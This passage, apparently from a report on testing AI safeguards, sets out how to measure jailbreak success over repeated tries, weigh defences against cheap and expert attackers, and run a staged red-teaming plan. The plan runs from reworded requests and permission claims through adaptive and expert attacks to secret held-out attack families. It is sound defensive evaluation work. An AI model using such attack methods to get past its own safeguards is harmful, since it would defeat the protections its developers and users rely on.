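The FIDO Alliance also limits face checks to five tries. At 7% per try, the formula gives an attacker a 30% chance of getting through within that limit. The true figure could be much lower if a fake that fails once usually fails again.

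An attacker who sees why a request failed can also improve the next one, so the chance of success may rise faster than the formula predicts. But the company may notice the failures. If it closes an account after 20 tries, an attacker with a 0.5% chance per try has only a 9.5% chance of success overall, unless opening another account is easy.

The best approach is to directly measure success after, say, 1, 10, 100 and 500 tries, using fresh attempts on each case and an attacker who can learn. Testers can then see whether the curve is flattening instead of assuming its shape.

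### Choosing between two defences

Success rates don't show which defence to buy, because cheap attackers usually outnumber experts. Suppose a company expects 10,000 cheap attackers and 10 experts, and can afford one of two defences. The first cuts the cheap attackers' success rate from 8% to 4%, and the second cuts the experts' from 60% to 20%. They prevent

$$10{,}000\times(0.08-0.04)=400 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times(0.60-0.20)=4$$

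successes respectively. The second defence looks far more impressive in a test, but it prevents more harm only if an expert's success does more than 100 times as much damage as a cheap attacker's. That is plausible if the experts want help with a biological weapon and the others want rude jokes, but unlikely if both groups are after the same thing.

The calculation changes if experts publish their methods. Suppose each successful expert has a 10% chance of doing so, and a published method gives the cheap attackers another 1,000 successes before the company fixes it. Without the expert defence, the chance that at least one expert publishes is

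$$1-(1-0.6\times0.1)^{10}\approx 46\%$$

With the defence it falls to about 18%, so the defence prevents about 280 cheap successes on average as well as the 4 expert ones. An expert's success now needs to do only about 30 times as much damage as a cheap one to justify choosing the expert defence.

Both calculations assume that attackers don't change their behaviour. In the weakest-link model, blocked attackers move to the next cheapest method, so the first defence might prevent fewer than 400 successes. The company should measure the 4% rate with attackers who can switch methods.

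### A test plan

Testers can start with cheap attacks and move on to costly ones. If a reworded request gets through, the developer can fix that before paying experts to look for more difficult attacks.

1. Write down the threat model, including what counts as success and how many tries an attacker gets. It should cover ways round the model, such as a stolen account, as well as attacks on the model itself. This stage finds no weaknesses, but it lets everyone agree later on whether an attack counts.

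2. Try trivial changes, such as rotating a picture, rewording a request or claiming to have permission. Run them on the undefended system too. A success shows that almost anyone can get through. If the attacks fail with and without the defence, they show nothing about what the defence adds.

3. Run a random search with a fixed number of queries. This shows whether an attacker with no special knowledge can find weaknesses by persistence. It also provides a check on gradient attacks, which should normally do better.

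4. Run known attacks, both separately and in combination, as FAR.AI did. This shows how well the system resists people who copy published methods, and whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

5. Design adaptive attacks. The testers should know how the defence works and have enough computing power to practise against it. A success shows what a well-informed attacker could do and at what cost, and *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how different that can be from the result of the previous stage. A failure is useful evidence only if the same attack works on the undefended system.

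6. Bring in skilled people. Several should work separately and log their hours, including the hours of those who fail. This can uncover weaknesses that programs miss and gives an estimate of the discovery cost. Someone less skilled should then follow the successful testers' notes, which measures the reuse cost much as a smartcard laboratory does.

7. Try attack families that the developers didn't see while building the defence. A separate team should choose them and keep them secret. This is the best available test of robustness transfer.

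8. Retest after each fix. Repeat the cheap stages in full, because a fix for one family can weaken resistance to another, and design a new adaptive attack against the fixed version. Check ordinary use again as well, since a system that refuses everything would pass all the earlier stages.

The secret attack families are hard to replace. Once the developers have seen the results and fixed the weaknesses, those families become known attacks, and the next test needs new ones. A developer who plans several rounds should therefore hold back a few families for the final round.

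The plan doesn't have to cost the same for every product. A company could automate the second, third and fourth stages and run them on each update, and pay for experts before a major release. It should run the later stages more often if the product could do serious harm, or if the company can't recall it after release, as with an open-weight model.

### No list of attacks is complete

Attackers can always invent a family of attacks that the testers left out, so no amount of testing can prove that a system is secure. ENISA accepts this for smartcards. It requires laboratories to consider every attack on its list, but warns that the list isn't exhaustive and encourages them to look for new ones.

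Testing an incomplete list of attacks can still show that a system is insecure, because one success is enough. It can also show that a particular attack now costs more than before. It is a mistake to report that a system "resists attacks" when the testers know only that certain families of attacks failed within a certain budget. FAR.AI's $14,000 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was still correct after someone found a universal jailbreak, because it described what the testers had tried.

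Secret attack families give some idea of how the system might handle an unexpected attack, but a few of them can't support a strong claim. If ten families were a random sample of all possible ones and none succeeded, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of all families would succeed. In practice, testers choose families they can think of, so the sample isn't random.

Two teams working separately can estimate how much they have missed. Suppose one finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's weaknesses, so it may have found about a quarter of all of them. That suggests a total of

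$$\frac{20\times15}{5}=60$$

of which the two teams have found 30. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, which makes the overlap too large. The estimate also leaves out weaknesses that neither team had the skill or equipment to find, so the developer still needs to watch for real attacks after release and add each new family to the next test.
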